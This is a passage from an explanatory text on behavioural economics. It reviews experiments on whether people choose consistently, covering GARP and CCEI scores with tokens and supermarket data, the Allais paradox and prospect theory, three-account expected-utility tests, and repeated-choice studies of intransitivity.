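| About 11 (42 children) | 2.1 | 0.96 | 62% |
| University students, about 21 (55) | 2.0 | 0.94 | 65% |
| Simulated random choices | 8.3 | 0.75 | 2% |

The simulation made random choices, picking each option as often as the real participants had. Even the youngest children chose much more consistently than the simulation, and the 11-year-olds were as consistent as economics students. Among the 11-year-olds, maths test scores were not significantly related to consistency, but with 37 children only a strong relation would have been significant.

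Harbaugh and colleagues warn against concluding that a quarter of seven-year-olds "can choose rationally", because the proportion who pass depends on the test. In an experiment by Reinhard Sippel, 24 of 42 students violated GARP when choosing among eight goods. When James Andreoni and John Miller had 142 students divide money between themselves and someone else, only 9% violated it.

### The same people with tokens and with groceries

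If consistency is an ability that people carry from one situation to another, those who score well in experiments with tokens should also score well when they shop. Chen and colleagues say they were the first to test this. They obtained members' purchase records from a chain of more than 400 supermarkets in southern China. Of these members, 6,144 had bought both meat and vegetables in every month of 2019 and 2020. In the summer of 2021, 1,055 of these shoppers took part in an experiment at a nearby store.

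The experiment was a simpler version of the Dutch one, with 22 rounds and 11 possible answers in each. In the example from the instructions, a token is worth 0.80 yuan in the blue account and 0.20 yuan in the red one. Someone who puts 40 of 100 tokens in blue and 60 in red has an equal chance of receiving 32 yuan or 12 yuan. For the supermarket data, the researchers added up each person's purchases by month, giving 24 baskets per person, each measured in kilos of meat and kilos of vegetables.

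The mean CCEI was almost identical for tokens (0.941) and groceries (0.946). However, 28.2% of people had no violations with tokens, compared with 15.5% with groceries.

But the two scores were almost unrelated. Their rank correlation was −0.01, where 1 means that both scores put people in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Someone near the top with tokens was about as likely to be near the bottom with groceries as near the top. The other three indices gave correlations between −0.01 and 0.05, so the choice of index doesn't explain the result.

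### Why equal averages mislead

Meat and vegetable prices vary too little to make the supermarket a hard test. A person choosing at random would score 0.847 there on average, but only 0.635 in the token experiment. The real shoppers therefore scored 0.10 above chance in the supermarket and 0.31 above chance in the experiment.

The difference is clearer in the permutation test, which shuffles each person's proportions among that person's budgets. At the 5% level, about 77% of the 1,055 people passed as approximate utility maximisers with tokens and about 23% with groceries. Those who passed with tokens were no more likely to pass with groceries (22.5%) than those who failed with tokens (23.1%).

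Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment with 302 other customers to find out whether the goods or the place made the difference. These customers did the token task, as well as a sharing task, in which they divided tokens between themselves and a stranger, and a food task, in which they spent 50 yuan on ham and tomatoes at realistic prices.

| Choices | People | Mean CCEI | Mean CCEI of random choices | Approximate maximisers |
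|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, first experiment | 1,055 | 0.941 | 0.635 | 77% |
| Tokens, second experiment | 302 | 0.943 | 0.635 | 86% |
| Sharing with a stranger | 302 | 0.927 | 0.572 | 79% |
| Ham and tomatoes, in the experiment | 302 | 0.950 | 0.773 | 44% |
| Meat and vegetables, in the supermarket | 1,055 | 0.946 | 0.847 | 23% |
| Meat and fruit, in the supermarket | 822 | 0.850 | 0.820 | 10% |

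The experiment with ham and tomatoes has the highest mean score in the table, yet fewer than half of its participants count as approximate maximisers. Much of the drop from 77% to 23% therefore appears even in an experiment, when people choose food at realistic prices.

It would be wrong to conclude that three quarters of shoppers buy their groceries at random. Someone who wants meat and vegetables in the same proportions whatever they cost will always fail the permutation test, like the person who always wants two parts cereal to one part milk. Many real shoppers may be rather like that. When Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function to each person's purchases, the average value of the number that describes substitution between the two foods was about −6. At that value, a 10% change in relative prices would alter the ratio of meat to vegetables by little more than 1%. (An average of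 this kind can owe a lot to a few extreme households, so it is only a hint.)

### What supermarket receipts leave out

The researchers set the prices and budgets in the experiment but had to reconstruct them for the supermarket. That reconstruction can make a shopper's choices look contradictory when they were consistent.

Adding up purchases by month is one source of error in the supermarket scores. The "price of meat" in a given month is what a person's meat would have cost at shelf prices, divided by its weight. Suppose pork costs 30 yuan a kilo and beef costs 60. If a shopper buys only pork in March and equal weights of both in April, her price of meat rises from 30 to 45, although neither shelf price has changed. Shelf prices also ignore discounts, so someone who bought extra pork because it was on offer appears to have bought it at full price. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis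 with only pork and leafy vegetables, and again with one common monthly price for all customers, and still found no correlation between supermarket scores and scores on the token task.

Stockpiling can also produce a false violation. Suppose that in January pork costs 20 yuan a kilo and vegetables 10, and a man buys 6 kilos of pork and 2 of vegetables for 140 yuan. He freezes half the pork. In February pork falls to 16 yuan and vegetables rise to 12, but his freezer is full, so he buys 1 kilo of pork and 10 of vegetables for 136 yuan. Each month he could have bought the other month's basket for 120 yuan, less than he spent, so his choices violate GARP even though they were not odd. Harbaugh and colleagues chose crisps and juice partly because children consume them quickly. The problem is fairly unlikely with fresh vegetables but more likely with meat.

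Tastes may also change over two years. Chen and colleagues split each person's purchases into two sets, such as spring and autumn, and measured how much the CCEI dropped when they combined the sets. The drop was 0.012 for spring and autumn, against 0.009 when they split the same purchases at random. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, though shoppers did lean towards vegetables in spring. There were similar small differences between meal times and other hours, and between discounted and full-price purchases. They found no clear change between 2019 and 2020, even though the pandemic began in between. Such changes in taste seem too slight to account for many of the violations.

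Receipts can also make people look more consistent than they are, because monthly totals may hide contradictions between one week's purchases and the next. Earlier studies of supermarket data reported even higher means: 0.976 in Echenique, Lee and Shum and 0.99 in Dean and Martin. Both studies assigned all households the same prices, which removes some of the variation the test needs, so the higher means don't show that those shoppers were more consistent than the Chinese ones.

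### Is the missing correlation just noise?

Two noisy scores can look unrelated even if the same ability influences both. One way to judge the noise is to check how well scores agree within one setting. For the supermarket, Chen and colleagues compared scores across different foods and, for 938 people with four years of purchases, across different pairs of years.

| Comparison | Rank correlation of CCEI |
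|---|---|
| Tokens and sharing | 0.41 |
| Tokens and food, both in the experiment | 0.31 |
| Sharing and food, both in the experiment | 0.25 |
| Supermarket: snacks and meat, against vegetables and fruit | 0.17 |
| Supermarket: snacks and fruit, against meat and vegetables | 0.10 |
| Supermarket: snacks and vegetables, against meat and fruit | −0.05 |
| Supermarket: one pair of years against another | 0.11 to 0.19 |
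| Tokens, against meat and vegetables in the supermarket | −0.01 |

Scores on the experimental tasks correlate moderately with each other, at about 0.4, while supermarket scores correlate at only about 0.15 between years. Noise is therefore a serious concern, but a rough calculation suggests that it doesn't fully explain the correlation of −0.01 between token and grocery scores. If a single ability produced all the agreement within each setting, that correlation should be about the square root of 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.24. With 1,055 people, chance would rarely move a correlation by more than 0.06, so −0.01 is much too low to fit this assumption.

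Chen and colleagues strengthened the case with a stricter measure, which scores how closely people's choices fit a utility function that would lead them to buy more of both goods whenever they had more to spend. On this measure, supermarket scores from different years correlated at 0.45 to 0.50, so something about a person's shopping does persist. Yet their correlation with scores on the token task was still −0.02.

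### Passing by rule of thumb

People's scores may agree across the experimental tasks, as far as they do, because people apply the same simple rule to similar screens. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 working paper by Geoffroy de Clippel, Ryan Oprea and Kareen Rozen, who found that people whose choices fit utility maximisation often rely on rules of thumb that mimic a utility function. For example, splitting the tokens evenly every time passes GARP for the same reason as spending half one's money on apples and half on oranges.

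Some people follow such a rule on purpose. Harbaugh and colleagues first tried their snack test on economics lecturers and graduate students, who knew the theory and were anxious not to look irrational. Most picked combinations at the extreme ends of the lists because they knew this would guarantee a pass, and gave less thought to which snacks they wanted. The researchers therefore had to find other adults for their comparison.

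Other people simply like rules. In *Identifying Rule-Based Rationality*, Halevy and Mayraz (2020) had people divide money between investments case by case, and also design a simple rule to do it for them. When they could choose either method for some further problems, most chose the rule.

In the second Chinese experiment, about a quarter of people chose near the middle whenever the two prices were similar. Of those who did this with tokens, 45% also did it when sharing with a stranger, compared with 20% of the rest. Chen and colleagues think the similar screens prompted the same habit in both tasks. They accept that the preferences could also be related, since a person who dislikes risk might also dislike unequal shares. But if they are right about the screens, even the moderate correlations among tasks overstate how far consistency carries over from one kind of decision to another.

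### One ability or several

Consistency scores in the two settings are associated with different things. In the supermarket, people who shopped more often were more consistent, with ten extra shopping days a month associated with a CCEI about 0.024 higher. In the token experiment, shopping frequency made no clear difference, but practice at the task helped, and the mean CCEI rose from 0.967 in the first 11 rounds to 0.981 in the last 11. People who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to choose plainly worse gambles, but their CCEI was no higher in either setting. In a later version of the study, Chen and colleagues add that the two scores predict different aspects of consumer behaviour, and suggest that consistency is a set of skills rather than a single ability.

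The differences by income, education, sex and age seen in the Dutch data did not appear in the Chinese token scores either, possibly because the Chinese group was less varied. Four fifths were women, only about one in twenty were born after 1990, and all were regular customers of the same chain.

These findings do not refute the link between consistency and wealth. Saving and investing are more like dividing tokens between two accounts than buying cabbage is, and a person who does one carefully may well do the other carefully too. But the claim that the ability "applies across domains" needs evidence from more than one domain, and it failed when researchers examined the same people's supermarket purchases. A high score on the token task is some evidence of how a person handles unfamiliar choices about money, but so far not of how consistently they shop.

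## Which rules of expected utility people break

A person whose choices satisfy GARP fits some utility function, but expected utility theory requires a function of one particular form. The best-known evidence against the theory is a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1952. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, gives the original prizes, in millions of francs:

- In the first choice, a person can have 100 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of 500, an 89% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of nothing.
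- In the second, she can have an 11% chance of 100 or a 10% chance of 500, and otherwise gets nothing.

Many people take the certain 100 in the first choice and the 10% chance of 500 in the second. Both answers seem sensible. In the first choice, a person avoids even a 1% risk of missing out on a fortune. In the second, she will probably get nothing whichever option she picks, so she gives up one percentage point of probability for a prize five times as large.

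No expected utility maximiser can give both answers. Preferring the certain 100 means that

u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(100) + 0.01·u(0),

and subtracting 0.89·u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0).

Preferring the 10% chance of 500 in the second choice means that

0.10·u(500) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(100) + 0.89·u(0),

and subtracting 0.89·u(0) leaves

0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(100).

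The two results contradict each other whatever the prizes are worth to her, so caution can't explain her choices.

### Why economists blamed independence

We can see where the conflict comes from by imagining that each option is a draw from the same 100 tickets.

| Option | 89 of the tickets | 10 of the tickets | 1 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: certain 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice: gamble | 100 | 500 | 0 |
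| Second choice: 11% chance of 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Second choice: 10% chance of 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Within each choice, the 89 tickets pay the same whichever option she takes. The two choices differ only in what those 89 tickets pay. Under the independence axiom, these tickets must not affect her preference, so she has to choose the safer option both times or the riskier option both times.

The pair of choices is compatible with the more basic rules. She could rank the four options, from best to worst, as the certain 100, the first gamble, the 10% chance of 500 and the 11% chance of 100. That ranking contains no cycle and respects stochastic dominance, the rule that a gamble is better if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each prize level and a better chance of reaching some.

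Mongin points out that blaming independence also requires assuming that people treat a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to a single lottery with the same final chances. Someone who doesn't might give Allais's answers without breaking independence. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, ran a version without stated probabilities, so participants had none to combine. They asked 156 money managers to choose between prospects that depended on the next day's change in the Dow-Jones index. In the first problem, 68% preferred a certain $25,000 to a bet that could pay $75,000 or nothing. When the payoff that both options shared was cut from $25,000 to nothing, 77% preferred the $75,000 bet. 53% of the managers made both choices.

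Mongin argues that Allais was concerned with the "rational man", not with describing how people behave, and thought that a very prudent person could reasonably make both choices. Economists did not treat the pair of choices mainly as an empirical refutation of expected utility theory until the late 1970s.

### Replacing probabilities with weights

In prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and a loss matters more than a gain of the same size. Each outcome's value is multiplied by a decision weight, which can differ from the outcome's probability. People give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and high ones.

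The original version of prospect theory weighted each outcome's probability separately, so it could value a worse gamble above a better one. Suppose a 10% chance gets a weight of 0.19, a 5% chance gets 0.13, and value equals the amount of money. A 10% chance of $100 is then worth 19. If we replace it with a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $99, the new gamble is worse, but its value comes to 13 + 12.87, or about 26.

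Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982, avoids this by weighting the chance of getting *at least* a given prize. The best prize gets the weight w(its probability). The second-best gets w(probability of one of the top two prizes) minus w(probability of the best), and so on. In the example, the $99 prize now gets 0.19 − 0.13 = 0.06, and the worse gamble is worth a little under 19, as it should be. Tversky and Kahneman adopted this method in 1992, applying it separately to gains and losses.

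Allais's choices are then easy to fit. Suppose w(0.10) = 0.19, w(0.11) = 0.20 and w(0.99) = 0.91, and winning 500 is worth 1.2 times as much as winning 100.

| Option | Value |
|---|---|
| Certain 100 | 1 |
| First gamble | 0.19 × 1.2 + (0.91 − 0.19) × 1 = 0.948 |
| 11% chance of 100 | 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 |
| 10% chance of 500 | 0.19 × 1.2 = 0.228 |

The certain 100 is preferred in the first choice and the chance of 500 in the second, because raising a probability from 99% to 100% adds 0.09 to its weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.01.

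### The same questions in 19 countries

Kahneman and Tversky based the 1979 theory on answers from small groups of students and academics. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the original 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, with the amounts of money adjusted to local incomes. The results replicated for 94% of the questions and for 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions. The comparisons closest to Allais's pair, which test whether people give extra weight to certainty, gave the predicted result in every country.

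However, 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979 when measured separately for each question in each country. In one question, people choose between a 20% chance of winning 4,000 and a 25% chance of winning 3,000. In 1979, 65% took the chance of 4,000, but 42% did when the same sums were losses. In the new data, both figures were 51%. The odds ratio between the two questions, which would be 1 if people answered them alike, fell from 2.56 to about 1.03. This comparison, which tests whether people's attitude to risk reverses when gains become losses, was the only one that failed to replicate. The other comparisons of this kind were also the least dependable across countries.

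Ruggeri and colleagues calculate that prospect theory can account for 91% of the pairs of answers and expected utility for about 44%. An Allais-type comparison has four possible pairs of answers. Expected utility allows two of them, and prospect theory allows those two and one more, so random answers would fit expected utility 50% of the time and prospect theory 75% of the time. Prospect theory still does well, because the extra pair it allows is common and the one it rules out is rare. But these are patterns across a population. For individuals, the most common number of departures from expected utility in the predicted direction was five out of thirteen comparisons.

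### Three scores for each person

Questions like these are designed to catch violations of particular rules, such as independence. They don't show how well the same people follow the more basic rules, which most alternatives to expected utility also assume. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) set out to test all the rules together.

In California, 168 undergraduates each played 50 rounds of a task that resembled the Dutch one, but here they spent a budget on tokens in three accounts, each with a one-in-three chance of being the one that paid. They saw the options as a three-dimensional graph and clicked on the combination they wanted.

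Dembo and colleagues gave each person three scores. All three are versions of the CCEI, but the standard gets stricter each time.

1. The choices must fit some utility function that rises with the tokens in each account. This is the ordinary CCEI.
2. The function must also respect stochastic dominance, so swapping the amounts between accounts must make no difference, as in the mirror-image test on the Dutch data.
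3. The function must have the expected utility form, u(*x₁*)/3 + u(*x₂*)/3 + u(*x₃*)/3, where the *x*s are the tokens in the three accounts.

Nobody can score higher on a stricter standard than on a looser one. Suppose that tokens cost 1, 2 and 4 in the three accounts, and a woman spends 50 to buy 10 in the first, 20 in the second and none in the third. Buying 20 in the first and 10 in the second would have given her the same chances of the same amounts for 40. This one choice limits her second score to at most 0.8, although her first score might still be 1.

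Individual students' choices illustrate these standards. One student bought about the same number of tokens in every account, whatever they cost, which fits expected utility with extreme caution. Another put almost everything in the cheapest account, which fits caring only about the average payout. A third spent roughly the same amount of money on each account, which maximises expected utility if u is the logarithm. A fourth often held equal numbers of tokens in two of the three accounts despite their different prices. No expected utility function fits this pattern, but a rank-dependent one could. A fifth often bought fewer tokens where they were cheaper, which no function that respects dominance can explain.

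### Why two accounts are not enough

The third account lets us distinguish intransitive preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, from incomplete ones, where a person has no settled preference between two options and may pick one today and the other tomorrow.

Suppose a man buys one kilo of a single fruit each Saturday and always spends $2.

| Saturday | Apples | Oranges | Pears | He buys |
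|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2 | $1 | $3 | Apples |
| Second | $3 | $2 | $1 | Oranges |
| Third | $1 | $3 | $2 | Pears |

The shopper bought apples when oranges were cheaper, oranges when pears were cheaper, and pears when apples were cheaper. These choices form a cycle, which violates GARP. But no two of them contradict each other, because whenever he chose one fruit over another, he could not afford the first on the day he bought the second. He could still have a definite preference between every two fruits.

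Hugh Rose proved in 1958 that when there are only two goods, every violation includes a direct contradiction between two purchases. Complete preferences that fail only transitivity never produce a direct contradiction, so researchers cannot use an experiment with two accounts to test whether intransitivity alone causes violations.

With three accounts, a student's choices can violate GARP without any two of them directly contradicting each other. But every student who violated GARP had at least one pair of rounds with a direct contradiction, and the median number of such pairs was four. For all but four students, removing only the direct contradictions required the same cut in budgets as removing all violations. This counts against theories such as regret theory, which allow someone to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It doesn't prove that the students had no preference between the options,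 since careless clicks or changes of mind could also produce direct contradictions.

### What happened as the standard rose

| Standard | Perfect score | Score above 0.95 | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any increasing utility function | 16.1% | 63.1% | 0.968 |
| One that respects dominance | 0% | 28.0% | 0.898 |
| Expected utility | 0% | 16.1% | 0.874 |

With a cut-off of 0.95, 62 of the 168 students failed the first standard. Another 59 failed when their choices also had to respect dominance, and only 20 more failed when their choices also had to fit expected utility.

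For 85.1% of students, the drop from a perfect score to the second score was larger than the drop from the second to the third. For 38.7%, there was no further drop after the second score. Dembo and colleagues conclude that departures from independence are small compared with departures from ordering (completeness and transitivity) and dominance. In a 2021 working paper, they had described the departures from independence as "statistically significant but minor".

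### How far the conclusion holds

Dembo and colleagues' test of the third standard is reasonably demanding even for people who meet the second, so the small drop probably doesn't just reflect an easy test. They simulated people who chose at random except that they never violated the second standard, and only about a fifth scored above 0.9 for expected utility. With two accounts, more than 80% did, so a similar result from 956 people in two-account experiments adds little.

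The 85% figure is less impressive than it looks, because part of it is automatic. Someone whose second score is 0.82 is already 0.18 short of perfect, and the further drop will rarely be that large. Nearly all simulated people with second scores between 0.80 and 0.85 showed the same pattern as the students. The comparison is more informative among those scoring above 0.95 on the second standard, where 65.5% of students showed the pattern but only 4.2% of simulated people did. (These scores come from sets of 25 rounds.) So the more careful students were closer to expected utility than respect for dominance alone would make them.

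Dembo and colleagues also tested each student separately. They drew 1,000 random sets of 25 rounds from that student's 50, compared the two gaps in each set, and found the first gap significantly larger for 84.5% of students. But they estimated the uncertainty by resampling those 1,000 results, so drawing more sets would shrink it even though the student had made no new choices. The test shows that the average over the sets is precise, not that the student would show the same difference in another 50 rounds.

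The order of the scores creates a more serious problem, because the CCEI depends on a person's worst inconsistency. Cutting all the budgets of the woman who paid 50 instead of 40 by a fifth also hides any breach of independence that would have needed only a 10% cut. A student whose second and third scores are equal may therefore still break independence regularly. Dembo and colleagues acknowledge that someone with a large first gap "may or may not be violating the independence axiom". Their alternative measure, based on how far choices lie from the best available ones, gave similar results, but it too depends on the worst choice.

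Keaton Ellis, Shachar Kariv and Erkut Ozbay provide better support by measuring how well different theories predict the same students' choices. Their measure uses all of a student's choices rather than depending on the worst one. Expected utility captured 85.1% of the predictable variation on average, and the alternative theories captured 85.2%. If the students had often broken independence in the ways those alternatives describe, the alternatives should have predicted their choices noticeably better.

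The result may not extend far beyond equal chances. Allais's pair depends on the difference between 99% and certainty, and three accounts that each pay a third of the time cannot produce a 99% chance. In a small group of 46 people whose two accounts had unequal chances, departures from ordering and dominance were only about as large as departures from independence. Dembo and colleagues also cite a review of 81 experiments by Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko, who call the Allais paradox "a fragile empirical finding". The paradox tends to appear when the options involve small probabilities or when the prizes are large and hypothetical. The replication in 19 countries used hypothetical money. The two bodies of evidence are compatible because they come from different kinds of choice.

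### Do people want the worse gamble?

Most economists treat paying 50 for chances that were on offer for 40 as a mistake, though someone might think the second account lucky or enjoy picking it, and then the choice would reflect a real preference. Some evidence supports the economists. In the Chinese experiment, people who did better on a reasoning test were less likely to choose plainly worse gambles. Tversky and Kahneman note that people violate dominance when the problem's wording or layout hides it. If people wanted the worse gamble, hiding the comparison should make no difference.

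The three-dimensional graph may have made breaches fairly hard to see. To avoid one, students had to rank three prices and then click on a point that gave them at least as many tokens in each cheaper account as in any more expensive one. It isn't surprising that no one did this in all 50 rounds, since someone who wants equal amounts will sometimes click slightly off and end up with 30 tokens at a price of 1 and 31 at a price of 2. But such a slip wastes only about 1% of what she spends on the two accounts, so it can't explain a median score of 0.898.

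Most students' low scores seem to come from repeated mistakes rather than a single bad round. If one mistake accounted for a student's whole shortfall, it would be missing from half of the random sets of 25 rounds, and the average shortfall would halve. Instead, it fell by only about a quarter, from 0.125 to 0.092. Repeated mistakes suggest lasting difficulty with the task or a poor rule of thumb. Showing people their dominated choices and letting them revise would be a more direct test.

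Rules of thumb can also raise scores, as they do on the ordinary consistency test. The students' choices may have been close to expected utility partly because some students followed rules such as always buying equal numbers of tokens.

### Theories that relax only independence

Rank-dependent utility and the 1992 version of prospect theory both satisfy dominance, at least in this experiment, so no choice of weights lets them fit a student's choices better than the second score. The second and third scores differed by 0.023 on average, which is the most these theories could gain over expected utility on this measure. Their extra complexity may bring little benefit for choices like dividing savings among a few investments. The weights matter more for insurance and lottery tickets, which involve small chances of large losses or gains, and the experiment gives no reason to give up the theories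 there.

The 1979 version of prospect theory wouldn't help either, although it permits some violations of dominance. It gives each account the same weight because each has the same one-in-three chance, so 10 tokens in one account and 20 in another are worth the same as the reverse. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that their later version cannot explain violations of dominance when people don't notice that one option dominates another. Dembo and colleagues suggest looking instead at models in which people consider only some of the options, or judge each option against a reference point that moves with the budget.

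## When the same choice is put to the same person again

The tests described so far compare a person's answers to different questions. A more basic test is to ask the same question twice. People often change their answers, even within an hour. What we can infer about them from this depends on whether the wording of the question changed, their understanding of it changed, or nothing did.

### Two explanations for a changed answer

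Suppose a woman picks gamble A over gamble B, and picks B over A ten minutes later. Nobody has told her anything new.

In an error model, a person has one fixed ranking of the options but doesn't always choose by it. The simplest version assumes that mistakes are equally likely in every choice. A more realistic version adds a random disturbance to each comparison, which makes mistakes more likely when two options are close in value. If A is better than B by *d* units of utility and the disturbance has standard deviation σ, the person picks A with probability Φ(*d*/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This probability is 84% when *d* equals σ and 60% when *d* is a quarter of σ.

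In a random utility model, her ranking itself varies. She carries a set of possible rankings, each with some probability, and on every occasion she chooses correctly by the one she has at that moment. The chance that she picks A over B is the total probability of the rankings that put A higher. (If the random disturbance attaches to each option instead of each comparison, the two accounts become mathematically the same, and the only disagreement is whether to call the variation a mistake or a change of taste.)

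### Cycles from a 10% error rate

Slips alone can make a stable person look intransitive. Suppose a man always ranks A above B and B above C, and slips in one choice out of ten. If a researcher asks him about each pair once, his answers form a cycle in two cases:

- He answers correctly on A–B and B–C but slips on A–C. The chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081.
- He slips on A–B and B–C but answers correctly on A–C. The chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009.

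Suppose a man ranks three gambles consistently but, when offered any two of them, picks the one he prefers only 90% of the time, with each choice independent of the others. If he chooses once from each pair, there is a 9% chance that his choices form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The chance is 25% for someone who tosses a coin each time. With five gambles there are ten pairs and ten possible trios, and the man's chance of at least one cycle rises to 45%. A researcher who tested 100 such men on five gambles would find cycles in about 45 of them, although none has a cyclic preference.

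Repeating the questions removes this problem. If the researcher asks about every pair 20 times and takes the majority answer, the person will slip ten or more times on a given pair less than once in 100,000 cases, so the majority answers will almost certainly match his ranking.

### Tversky's search for cycles

Amos Tversky used this method in 1969 with five gambles. From each gamble to the next, the chance of winning rose a little and the prize fell a little, starting at a 7/24 chance of $28.00 and ending at an 11/24 chance of $22.40, in modern money. He expected people to ignore the 1/24 difference between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to notice the 4/24 difference between the first and last and take the better chance. Anyone who did both would choose each gamble over the next, but the last over the first.

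In "Intransitivity of Preferences" (1969), Amos Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. He gave them each pair of gambles 20 times, with other questions in between. When he counted the option a person chose more often as the preferred one, he found cycles, and the experiment became the standard evidence that people have intransitive preferences.

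In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober dispute that reading. They note that when Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a more suitable test, only one of Tversky's violations remained significant. They also argue that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even if the person has a transitive ranking on each occasion.

Their example is an academic adviser who teaches in a different building each day and always meets her student at whichever of two places is nearer to her classroom.

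| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

A person prefers the alumni centre to the library on two days out of three, the library to the coffee shop on two out of three, and the coffee shop to the alumni centre on two out of three. Her majority choices form a cycle, even though ranking the places by their distance from a classroom cannot produce one.

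Shifting rankings still put a limit on what she can do. For any three options, the probabilities must satisfy

P(*x* over *y*) + P(*y* over *z*) − P(*x* over *z*) ≤ 1.

The adviser's numbers give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is the most allowed. A second adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. His numbers give 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is too high, even though he looks more sensible. No mixture of rankings can produce his choices, because the coffee shop can rank above the alumni centre only when the library ranks above the alumni centre or the coffee shop ranks above the library. Each of those happens 10% of the time, so at least one happens at most 20% of the time, but he chooses the coffee shop over the alumni centre 30% of the time.

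By this standard, six of Tversky's eight participants had choice frequencies outside the limit, but only one exceeded it by more than chance could explain, and another was borderline. Regenwetter and colleagues then reran the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each made 818 choices across three sets of gambles: updated versions of Tversky's, a set with equal average payouts, and a set with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. One student broke the limit significantly in both money sets, and nobody did in the set with other prizes.

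They attribute the failures to chance, since a 5% test applied 54 times should produce two or three. But both failures come from the same person and each has a p-value below 0.01, which makes that explanation less convincing. One of the 18 students probably did choose in a way that no mixture of rankings can explain.

The larger difficulty is that the model permits so much. Someone who tosses a coin for every choice passes easily, because 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 is well below 1. In the set with equal average payouts, one student's answers fitted the model despite containing 55 cyclic trios over the 20 rounds, when coin tossing would produce about 50. So a pass shows only that the data don't require cyclic preferences, which is much weaker than showing that a person has a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data. In *Testing Mixture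 Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) points out that the model also assumes a person samples a preference afresh for every choice, whereas moods and rules of thumb presumably last longer than one question.

In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found many people whose majority choices formed the predicted cycles. Their model, in which people compare gambles one feature at a time, fitted most individuals very well. This doesn't contradict the reanalysis, because Ranyard and Taylor apply the majority standard that the adviser fails. The classrooms explain the adviser's cycle, but nobody has shown what would make a student's ranking of five gambles rotate in just the way Tversky predicted. Tversky's explanation remains plausible for some people, though the evidence does not support the general claim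 that human preferences are intransitive.

### Fifteen menus, five times each

Tversky picked gambles that would provoke cycles. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, used a wider range of choices and asked whether people become more consistent as they repeat them. At the universities of Bonn and St Andrews, 308 people chose from 15 menus of two, three or four lotteries. They saw every menu five times, making 75 choices each, without feedback in between. They could also answer "I'm not choosing now", which cost them half a euro or half a pound if the computer later picked that menu for payment.

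| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Choices fit some ranking without ties | 34% | 57.5% |
| Choices also fit expected utility | 24% | 40% |
| Changed their choice when other lotteries were removed | 62% | 33% |
| Broke transitivity | 25% | 12% |
| Broke independence | 32% | 25% |
| Chose a dominated lottery | 7% | 3% |
| Put off at least one choice | 16% | 15% |
| Average time per choice | 20.7 seconds | 8.1 seconds |

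Practice clearly helped, although the participants learned nothing new about the lotteries. They came to contradict themselves about the same few options roughly half as often. Breaches of the independence axiom fell much less, and that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The test of independence compared people's choice between two lotteries with the same average payout to their choice between the same two with every chance of winning cut in half. Even in the last round, people broke the axiom about a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for someone picking at random.

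People did not become less likely to put off choosing. About 40% of the cases came from the menu with halved chances, where the probabilities had three decimal places and neither lottery was plainly better. Twenty people refused to choose from that menu all five times. Some may have found the choice too much trouble for a small prize, but others may have had no preference, in which case the completeness axiom fails for them and practice can't change that.

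A person who is consistent within each round can still change her mind between rounds. Of the 81 people whose choices fitted a ranking in both of the first two rounds, only 42 revealed the same ranking twice. Of the 141 whose choices fitted a ranking in both of the last two rounds, 99 did. The table therefore partly shows people settling on a preference during the experiment. After the last round, Dohmen and Gerasimou showed people the pairs on which their first and last answers differed, without saying which answer was which. People preferred their last choice in 71% of cases and their first in about a quarter. This supports the idea that they had worked out what they wanted, though the later choice was also easier to remember.

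To judge all 75 choices together, Dohmen and Gerasimou treated changed answers as possible ties. When someone sometimes chose lottery A and sometimes lottery B from the same menu, the researchers assumed that person ranked both at the top. This is a demanding test, because the two lotteries must then tie wherever they appear together. On this standard, 26% of people fitted a single ranking throughout and 17% fitted expected utility (22% if only the menus of two lotteries count). Only 11% fitted a ranking without needing any ties.

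Nobody in the experiment always chose one lottery over a second, the second over a third and the third over the first. For 90% of people, the majority choices contained no cycle of the kind Tversky looked for. But it is often impossible to tell from the data whether a changed answer reflects a tie or a shifting ranking. Of the 68 people whose choices met the study's two conditions for random utility, 65 made choices that also fitted a single ranking with ties.

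Very few people chose a dominated lottery here, whereas the students in Dembo and Kariv's study often did when they spent a budget on three accounts. Dohmen and Gerasimou suspect that the different tasks and displays explain most of the difference.

### The same outcomes in different words

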